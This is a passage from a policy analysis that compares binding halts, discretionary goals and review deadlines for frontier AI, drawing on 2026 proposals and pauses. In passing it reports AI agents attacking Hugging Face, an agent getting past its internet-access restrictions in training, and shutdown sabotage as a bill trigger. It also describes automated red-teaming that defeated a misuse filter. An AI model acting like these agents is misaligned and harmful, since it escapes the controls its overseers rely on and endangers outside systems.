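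| 120 days, or the end of the time limit at rung 2 if that comes first | Halt to training, internal use and release, except for work on safeguards | 29 August |

The first 14 days allow for ordinary delays. After that, an independent certifier only has to determine whether the filter exists and works as the plan requires, and nobody has to decide whether the developer is to blame.

Later milestones keep their original dates, however late the filter is. Suppose the filter arrives on 15 July and outside experts are due to finish attacking it by the end of that month. A month-long attack can finish by mid-August, about two weeks late, and the developer has a strong reason to start it immediately. If the developer's own staff carry out the attack instead, the milestone counts as missed.

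A single all-or-nothing stop is simpler, but it may deter less. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would cost the developer $100 million, but the developer thinks there is only a 5% chance that the authority will go through with it. The expected cost is $5 million. If a ban on larger training runs would cost $20 million and the developer thinks it 80% likely, the expected cost is $16 million, more than three times as much.

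Small steps also show early whether the authority will follow through. If the training ban takes effect on 15 May, the developer has reason to expect the halt on 29 August. If the authority cancels the ban, the public learns in May that the halt is unlikely and has three months to object.

The schedule has its own weaknesses. A training ban has no effect on a developer that had no larger run planned, and a rich developer may be willing to accept the lesser steps. Developers may also propose milestones that are easy to meet, so someone independent has to approve the plan at rung 1. Gradual steps are also the wrong response to a sudden danger. If criminals defeat the interim measures in June, the halt should begin at once, even if the developer is only slightly behind schedule.

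### Why an authority may not carry out its threat

The main theoretical difficulty with both caps on renewals and escalation is that an authority may have good reason to threaten a halt in March and to waive it in September. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic statement is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

One of their examples is houses on a flood plain. Society would prefer to have no houses there, but once people have built them, it would rather pay for dams than let them flood. If people knew that the government would never build dams, they would live elsewhere. But they expect it to protect their houses, so they build on the plain and the government then pays for dams. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

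A developer that expects a waiver is in much the same position as the house builders. Suppose it reaches the end of its time limit and needs another six months to finish the safeguards. In invented units, relying on interim measures for those six months would bring an expected harm of 6, while under a halt the public would lose 10 from not being able to use the product. If the developer had expected a halt, it would have worked faster and finished on time at an extra cost of 2.

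| What the developer expects | What the authority does | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| A halt | Nothing, because the safeguards are ready | 2 |
| A waiver | Grants the waiver | 6 |
| A waiver | Carries out the halt | 10 |

On the last day, the waiver is the better choice, since 6 is less than 10. But the developer can predict this, so it does not hurry, and the public loses 6 instead of 2.

The general argument takes one more term. Let *S* be the benefit to society, *x* the developer's early effort and *π* the strictness of the authority's later decision. On the day, *x* is in the past, so the authority chooses *π* to satisfy ∂*S*/∂*π* = 0. The best plan made in advance would instead satisfy

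∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*π*) = 0.

The extra term is the value of the effort the developer makes because it expects strictness. It is zero only if the developer does not respond to its expectations or its response makes no difference to society. This is a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period case.

The argument does not assume that the authority is weak or shortsighted. Kydland and Prescott write that even policymakers who are not "stupid or evil" should follow rules, because choosing the best action each time leads to a worse result overall. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* notes that this work earned the two economists a Nobel Prize, and also applies the idea to tax policy and financial regulation.

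An authority can sometimes escape the problem by building a reputation. In the example, carrying out the halt is 4 worse than granting a waiver, but the public gains 4 each time a later developer finishes on time as a result, so two such developers would more than make up for the loss. This works less well when there are few frontier developers, and when the officials who would take the blame for the first halt may have left before the benefits appear.

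The argument for rules also weakens if the authority learns something important between the threat and the deadline, such as new tests showing that the danger was much smaller than everyone believed. A waiver would then be correct. But a rule can allow for such cases. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers fix them beforehand. The AI rule could cancel the halt if two independent laboratories find the model below the threshold, without letting the authority cancel it merely because it would be costly.

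### Making the consequences more likely to happen

The authority is most likely to carry out a step that it would want to take even if the step no longer deterred anyone. In the example, a ban on new customers might do the public 1 unit of harm and prevent an expected 2 units, so the authority gains nothing by waiving it. A ban on larger training runs does little about customers who misuse the existing model, so the authority may be tempted to drop it. The early steps should therefore reduce the danger as well as put pressure on the developer. If the danger is that a model might sabotage its developer's own systems, restricting internal use does both.

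Another remedy is to give the decision to someone other than the body that set the date. A regulator that works with the developer every week will hear a lot about the engineers' difficulties, and may not want to admit that its timetable was unrealistic. A separate board could decide only whether the developer had met the milestone, with no power to reconsider the timetable. But an outside decision-maker also needs a fixed consequence to apply, or it may only set another date. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which the US Environmental Protection Agency was six years late with a set of regulations. A federal court called the delay "egregious" and then set new deadlines.

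The law can also require a vote to prevent the consequence instead of a vote to impose it. Suppose two bodies must both agree, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing. A halt then happens one time in four if they must agree to impose it, and three times in four if they must agree to prevent it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

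Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 takes the opposite approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator that finds a grave risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department must take the evidence to a federal judge, who decides whether to stop the release. The threat must be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. No other department or official could order a suspension. The judge is independent of both the company and the department, but work continues until the judge acts. A developer that was two years late with its safeguards could keep working if nobody could show that a disaster was imminent.

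Requiring a vote to prevent a halt will not help if the legislature always votes to prevent it. Lawmakers may rescue a popular product a week before the halt, just as Congress has cancelled automatic spending cuts it had enacted. To counter this sort of temptation, Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple, so that everyone can see when policymakers depart from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after a two-year delay.

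Two years would be a long time in AI, but a shorter delay could serve the same purpose. A law might apply a relaxed deadline only to developers that reach rung 2 at least six months after the change. Lawmakers could still correct a bad rule, but not for a developer whose halt was about to begin. Stricter rules could take effect immediately. The exception for emergencies would need to be limited to narrow cases, such as a hospital service with no substitute, because a developer facing a halt can always describe its situation as an emergency.

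## The case for judgment and public goals instead of binding dates

Developers or regulators have to choose a time limit, a cap on renewals or a schedule of escalation before anyone knows what the danger will look like. Some people think nobody can yet choose these well, and that a company bound by a bad rule will either follow it without any benefit or look for a way around it. They want developers to publish dated goals and regular reports on the risk, and to wait for the evidence before deciding whether to stop. Anthropic rewrote its policy along these lines in 2026.

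### What Anthropic removed and what replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compared it with earlier versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and the implied promise to pause.

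Some demanding safeguards are also no longer Anthropic's own obligations. RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights, now appears only among recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had also promised an "affirmative case", much like a safety case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3 doesn't include this promise, and its only threshold for automated research is much higher. To reach it, a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress (at the 2018–2024 rate) into one year.

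The company did not lower the protections it already had. It promises to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if a rival had none. Williams and Freund point out that under version 3 it instead starts from weaker requirements and adopts stricter ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It might therefore still hold back a model that lacked strong safeguards, but mainly when its rivals were doing the same or were well behind. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional commitments. Outside the policy, Amodei has also promised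 to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely.

Anthropic uses two kinds of document that partly take the place of binding dates. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, most with target dates, for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that failing to meet them would reflect poorly on it, but they are not binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from all the models Anthropic has released and from internal models that add significant risk. It must also explain why the company decided to go ahead.

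The reports come with some checks. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk other companies already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has cut a significant amount from the public version. Most Anthropic staff can read the uncut version.

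### Rivals who carry on

Anthropic's main stated reason for the change was that its competitors would not stop when it did. It argued that if it fell behind while building safeguards, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Amodei made a similar argument in November, writing that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

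A comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the argument with rough numbers. Suppose a careful developer thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then seem to lower the chance of things going well.

The risk of losing the lead depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the careful developer stays ahead and 60% if the rival takes the lead. A short pause would raise the 80% to 82%, but with probability *r* it would hand the lead to the rival. The chance of a good outcome would then be 82% × (1 − *r*) + 60% × *r*, which is better than 80% if *r* is below about 9%. If the pause raised the careful developer's figure to 90% instead, the developer could accept a risk of up to about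 33%. So the argument is strong against a two-year halt and much weaker against a six-week one, unless rivals are only weeks behind.

Defenders of version 3 add that some rivals would welcome a pause by Anthropic. They doubt that one company's restraint would cause a general slowdown, and think it might well help competitors raise money and recruit. They also think a leading company can argue for a general slowdown more credibly than one that has stopped competing.

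A law or an agreement that also bound the company's rivals would answer most of these arguments against one company binding itself. Williams and Freund accept that the problem of rivals is real, and say that by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. But the company's defenders have other objections to binding stops, which would also apply to a law.

### Evidence that shows neither safety nor danger

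One objection to binding dates is that the evidence can stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready, so the uncertainty did not stop its work. Without them, a default-to-pause rule with a six-month limit would have halted the model in November 2025 on evidence that few outsiders would have found alarming. Defenders of version 3 expect such periods of uncertainty to be long and common. They fear that if a company paused during one, it would seem to be raising a false alarm, and governments would take its next warning less seriously.

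Supporters of binding dates would decide such cases by who bears the burden of proof. The two sides disagree about how much harm a needless halt does. Those who favour judgment count the lost credibility as well as the lost product, so they are less willing to stop on weak evidence.

### Pressure on the people who test the models

Version 3's defenders also argue that a binding stop distorts the findings that are supposed to trigger it. If a company must halt when its staff find a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the capability is absent or the safeguards are good enough. They can reach that conclusion without lying, because borderline results are easy to interpret favorably.

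Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, has said he felt the pressure himself as the company approached the higher thresholds, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account is first-hand, but he also argued for removing the rule, and he gives no example of a finding that changed because of the pressure.

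If findings did change, the public could rely much less on clean reports. Suppose 100 of 300 models are dangerous, and honest testing would identify 90 of those and wrongly flag none of the others. About 5% of the models with clean reports (10 of 210) would then be dangerous. If the prospect of a halt led staff to explain away half of the alarming results, 55 dangerous models would get clean reports, and the share would rise to about 22% (55 of 255).

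But accurate reports do not stop a dangerous model by themselves. In the example, the binding rule halts the 45 dangerous models that staff still report. Without the rule, staff report all 90, and the number halted depends on how often the company acts on those reports.

| Chance that the company stops after an honest warning | Dangerous models stopped by judgment | Dangerous models stopped by the binding rule |
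|---|---|---|
| One in three | 30 | 45 |
| One in two | 45 | 45 |
| Two in three | 60 | 45 |

More generally, if a binding rule leads staff to explain away a share *s* of alarming findings, relying on the company's judgment stops more dangerous models only when the company acts on more than 1 − *s* of all alarming findings. If staff explained away only a tenth of findings under the rule, the company would have to act on more than nine in ten to do better. The case for judgment therefore requires that binding stops distort findings a good deal and that companies usually stop when their own staff report danger.

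The share *s* also depends on who does the testing. Supporters of dwell limits propose having an outside certifier sign the finding. The certifier would still depend on the developer for evidence but, unlike the developer's own staff, would lose nothing when a halt begins.

Dropping the binding stop removes only some of the temptation to understate risk, because a company whose Risk Report admits to a serious danger may still face lawsuits, new laws or a fall in its share price. Williams and Freund also observe that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the old exception for when rivals were careless, it would have had a reason to claim that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. Version 3 still allows decisions based on comparisons with rivals, but the board and the Trust have to approve them.

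### Goals that staff can reach

Under the old policy, Anthropic chose safeguards based on what would make the risk acceptable, without first asking whether anyone could build them in time. Defenders of version 3 think this worked when the target was difficult but possible. Making models resist attempts to extract help with weapons took co-operation from many teams with other priorities, and a published requirement with senior backing helped secure that co-operation.

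Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next level's higher thresholds within two years. Protecting the weights against state-backed thieves in that time would, on this view, have required a pause of perhaps several years or something nearly as drastic. Karnofsky regards the strictest published standard, RAND Security Level 5, as currently impossible. This left Anthropic to choose between projects that would probably fail and ordinary improvements that did not lead to that level of protection.

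A fixed requirement can also direct effort to the wrong work. The ASL-3 rules led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of weights. Defenders of the change suspect that the company neglected many small, dull repairs that would have made it generally harder to attack. A binding milestone written in 2025 would have committed Anthropic to the same priorities.

Some of this evidence could support the other side. Anthropic built its strongest safeguards against misuse while it had a policy that threatened a pause. Karnofsky credits the public goal and the potential embarrassment of missing it more than the threat, but since both were present, the ASL-3 case doesn't show which mattered more. The roadmap is a better test because its goals are public, nearly all of them have dates, and missing one does not trigger a pause.

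### How the first roadmap goals turned out

Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the wording of goals the company has finished, changed or dropped, and the current roadmap includes a log of changes. By the end of November 2026, five of the goals below had come due, and Anthropic had completed one that was not due until 2027.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects begun, as announced on 2 April |
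| Write an internal report on data retention and safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May, later moved to 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" by the second date, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |
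| Build an internal method of defeating safeguards that matches outside attackers | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met three of the five goals on their original dates. Ten days before the study of extreme security was due, the company postponed it by four and a half months and moved the staff to a broader programme of security repairs, which it thought would do more good. Supporters of judgment want companies to have this sort of freedom.

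The delay may still have had a drawback, since Anthropic might have changed its mind about isolated networks earlier if it had kept the original date. In May, it doubted that they were feasible within the next year or two. In October, after building prototypes, it said it planned to put systems for running its models into isolated environments soon.

The goal about Claude's principles is harder to grade. Anthropic kept the published principles up to date and reported its tests of the model's behaviour. It began checking a sample of its training data against the principles, then ended the routine checks because they had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a good reason to stop if the checks were well designed. But the company challenged its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date with that part unfinished.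 A regulator using automatic escalation would probably have recorded a missed milestone.

The early success could also make short binding deadlines easier to meet. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past its filter on biological weapons. It gave an automated system the same eight questions and tested it against three generations of the filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months. If other developers can do the same, the month-long attack in the invented ladder could shrink to a few days. But Anthropic set, ran and judged the test itself, so an outside trial would be worthwhile.

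None of these goals commits Anthropic to stopping on a particular date. The company aims to finish its main programme of security repairs by 1 July 2027, yet considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates prove right, the capability will arrive months before the repairs are complete, and the roadmap does not require Anthropic to wait. Another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due on 15 January. The company can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why there isn't one.

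### Pauses that companies chose in 2026

The table above mostly covers preparation. The cases below, in which companies did stop in 2026, help show whether companies stop when they should. In each case, the company itself made the decision and set any terms for resuming.

| Work held back | Start | End, or condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training to prepare its latest models for release | August (announced on the 18th) | Lasted two weeks |
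| OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | On hold by 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk simulated tasks used in training | Summer (disclosed on 31 August) | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and some use of its most capable models | September | When OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards |
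| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic: pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model | November | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |

OpenAI's August pauses came after it discovered that its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its September pause came after another containment failure, which OpenAI traced to an agent that had got past restrictions on its internet access during training. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the GPT-6.1 Astra decision among a run of incidents that summer and autumn, and attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

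How the September pause ended is unclear. In its November proposal for common standards, OpenAI writes that it "paused" its most capable models in September to do safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The past tense suggests the pause is over, but the statement gives no end date and does not identify the safeguards that made the company confident enough to resume. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI met its own condition for resuming or relaxed it.

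Anthropic's delay is better documented. Amodei says that no incident prompted it and that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company used the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one model and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

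Some of the best evidence for judgment is that Anthropic, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, held back its next model for much the same reason as it would have under the old policy, though no rule required it to. It stopped before training began, when stopping was least disruptive and no existing customer lost a product. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

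The delay is also default-to-proceed, since training can presumably begin if nobody at Anthropic makes a decision in January. Amodei says he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. The company has published no test for what would satisfy it.

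Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it joined the stock market, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading cannot show that the delay caused the rise, and investors might react very differently to a longer halt. Still, the rise is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any pause.

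### Whether anyone can rely on discretion

Critics of version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy accept that companies sometimes stop. They object that the same discretion would have let those companies continue, and that outsiders cannot know beforehand which a company will choose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the policy as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He says Anthropic promises to make a good argument for going ahead, then decides for itself what counts as one.

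Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3 negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and they concluded that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. But they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A halt under the old policy would have warned the public, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable danger and justifies deployment anyway would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

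Publishing more helps only if the contents are honest. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. Williams and Freund similarly complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out.

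The pauses of 2026 cannot settle the argument, because companies announce when they stop but have less reason to announce that executives refused a halt staff had asked for. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often companies act on internal warnings, and the case for judgment depends on that figure. Several of OpenAI's pauses also followed embarrassing incidents that had drawn wide attention. These pauses show that the company will stop after a visible failure, which is easier than stopping over a worrying test result.

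All six of the 2026 halts applied to training, evaluation, internal use or a new release, and none withdrew a model that the public could already buy. Those with known lengths lasted weeks. The developer in the invented ladder faces a different decision, because it already sells the dangerous model and may have to give up the income for many months. The 2026 cases are therefore weak evidence either way about whether a company would withdraw such a model unprompted.

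Even the Anthropic delay is open to doubt. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that lying about this would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it, and a third argues that Anthropic gave up something real by moving researchers to safety work. An evaluator with access to the company's training schedule and records of computer use could find out whether the delay changed anything, and could also report in January whether the security work was finished when training began.

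## The case for putting the deadline on the government reviewer

If a developer needs an agency's approval to release a model, the agency can block the release by doing nothing. Under default-to-pause, an agency that is short of staff or afraid of blame could hold a safe model for years without ruling against it. People who worry about this more than about developers stalling want to put the deadline on the reviewer, with a default-to-proceed rule that lets the release go ahead if the reviewer misses it.

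### Why a reviewer might never finish

The public will blame a reviewer who approves a model that later helps someone make a weapon, but hardly anyone will notice what customers lose while a harmless model sits in review. A reviewer therefore has a reason to keep testing longer than is worthwhile.

Suppose the first month of testing prevents 20 units of expected harm, each further month prevents half as much as the one before, and the public loses 4 units for every month of delay (all figures are invented). Testing is worth the delay for the first three months, when it prevents 20, 10 and 5 units. A reviewer who feels only a tenth of the public's loss will continue testing for six months. The extra three months prevent about 4.4 units of harm, while the public loses 12.

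A review can also go on indefinitely if nobody can meet its standard. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). White House officials at first required Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of its frontier models before it could re-release the new ones. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that security experts thought this might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the department partially restored access to one of the models, Mythos 5. The hold ended because officials relaxed their condition, which no rule required them to do.

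Some supporters of regulation also fear arbitrary holds. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants strong federal regulation, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

Delays have been longer in other industries. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and that AI may soon overload that process with new candidates. Much of that time is spent on clinical trials, so not all of it is official delay. Amodei also applies the lesson only to products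 that AI helps invent. For frontier models, he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

A White House executive order of 2 June invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final order cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, after concerns that the original proposal would make American companies less competitive. The scheme is voluntary, and Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause ruling out any new mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

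### OpenAI's deadline for the agency

On the same day, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The requirement would start only once the agency had enough expertise and capacity, and the law would set thresholds for when a new version needed another evaluation.

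CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. CAISI would have to finish its review within a "defined statutory timeline", but OpenAI does not say how many days that should be. If CAISI missed the deadline because of a staff or hardware shortage or a similar reason, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

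The model can therefore go on sale whether CAISI approves of it, objects to it or doesn't finish evaluating it. The deadline limits how long the evaluation can delay the release. In November, OpenAI's leaders took a stricter position, writing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. An unfinished evaluation doesn't show that safeguards are sufficient, so the two proposals are hard to combine unless someone other than CAISI judges the safeguards.

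In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through OpenAI's document provision by provision. Khan argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is in effect a well-funded government testing team attached to a disclosure rule. This arrangement may be adequate for most risks, since a developer that ignores a warning could lose customers or face a lawsuit. It is weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterwards doesn't undo them.

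Khan also objects that the requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI can keep up, so more models are released unexamined when the agency is busier.

A deadline alone doesn't remove a shortage of review capacity, and the default determines whether that shortage leads to unreviewed releases or a growing queue. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submits four models a year and CAISI can finish ten reviews a year, then under default-to-proceed, ten of the 20 models are released without a completed review. Under default-to-pause, none are, but the queue grows by ten models a year. After two years it holds 20, and a newly submitted model waits about two years for review.

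More money might help the government reviewer meet its deadline, though not quickly. Khan puts the funding implied by the draft Great American AI Act at about $100 million a year, and expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more and building classified computing facilities. One response is to use private assessors. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that grew out of that draft, provides for licensed independent organisations to assess the largest developers. Khan doubts that private assessors are necessary with so few developers, and thinks government evaluators might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

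### A 120-day review with a 60-day limit

Suppose the developer in the invented ladder submits a new model for review on 1 March. The law gives the agency 60 days, until 30 April, but the review takes 120 days, until 29 June. Suppose also that this agency, unlike CAISI in OpenAI's plan, may block a model it finds dangerous.

Under default-to-proceed, the developer releases the model on 30 April while the agency keeps testing. If the agency discovers in June that outside experts can get past the filter, it can order the developer to withdraw the model. By then hospitals depend on the model, and someone may already have used it to plan an attack. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw them.

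Under default-to-pause, the model stays off the market until 29 June. The rule keeps a dangerous model from ever reaching the public, but it also delays a safe one by 60 days more than the law intended. If the agency had needed two years, the public would have waited that long.

| Default on 30 April | If the model proves safe | If the model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | On sale from 30 April | On sale for 60 days before the agency can act |
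| Pause | On sale from 29 June | Never on sale |

As with the standard of proof, the better default depends on how the harm from a dangerous model compares with the loss from holding back a safe one. Pausing may well be better for a model that can help plan work with a pathogen, while proceeding is probably better for a small update to a model the agency has already examined. Any single default will therefore be wrong for some models. The law could let routine updates proceed when the time runs out but hold any model that earlier tests placed on a rung of the ladder.

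Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extra 60 days would give the agency exactly enough time here. With an extra 30, it would still be testing on 30 May, and the law would again need a rule for whether the model could go on sale. An extension helps with ordinary delays, but it still needs a default for when it runs out.

Default-to-proceed also gives the developer a reason to slow the review down. If the developer takes three weeks to answer a question about its filter, the agency loses more than a third of its 60 days. The law can stop the clock while the agency waits for information, but an agency that wants more time could then keep asking questions. An outsider would have to decide which requests were reasonable.

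### Who faces the clock in the other proposals

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's document appeared. The framework makes the developer responsible for allowing enough time. A developer would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, and would be in violation if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. In the example, a developer that released its model on 30 April, when its evaluator needed until 29 June, could be in violation, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let it go ahead without penalty.

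But the breach wouldn't stop the model by itself. Under the options Anthropic offers, an agency may seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic sets no deadline for the agency to decide, so the model stays on the market if the agency is slow.

Several of Anthropic's options would limit the agency's power. One would require it to ask a court to impose any penalty. Another would let it act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. A third would let it impose emergency measures before going to court, but they would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Anthropic's draft bill in October would require the agency to go to court.

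Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a further fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

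ARI's blueprint has the opposite default for ordinary disputes. Developers would have to write their own conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks, and where people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks work should halt until they resolve the disagreement. The blueprint sets no time limit for doing so. A government that doubted the filter in the example might therefore hold the model longer through an ordinary dispute than through an emergency order.

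The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, goes furthest towards default-to-pause once an order has been issued. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no deadline for the court to rule.

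Before an incident, however, the bill lets models run. It requires no review before release, so an unfinished evaluation would not delay a release. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which prompted the bill, began in a test, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the attack might not have triggered the new power.

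The bill sets a fine of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. For the smallest company the bill covers, which earns $500 million a year from its model, the maximum fine is about 15 times that daily revenue. A company earning $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it stop. The attorney general could also go to court.

| Proposal | Who has to act in time | If they do nothing |
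|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, within a period set by law | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic, June framework | The developer, which must give its evaluator enough time | The agency may seek a penalty, but the model stays in use until it succeeds |
| ARI, emergency order | The government within 72 hours, then the court within a fixed period | The order lapses |
| ARI, disputed safeguard | Nobody in particular | The halt continues |
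| Lieu and Moran | The company within 48 hours, then the secretary within five days | The order stands |

Critics of the Lieu-Moran bill think even a power reserved for emergencies would have side effects. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that companies might do only what the government required instead of competing on safety. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

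### What happened when drug reviewers had deadlines

Deadlines can change a reviewer's decisions as well as their timing. The best-known evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a 1992 law took effect, drug companies have paid the agency fees that help fund its reviewers, and the agency has aimed to act on most applications within a set time. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market, so the FDA combines a deadline with default-to-pause.

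*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched up in the last weeks before review deadlines once the law that set those deadlines took effect. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were also more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later.

| Later problem | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% confidence interval |
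|---|---|---|
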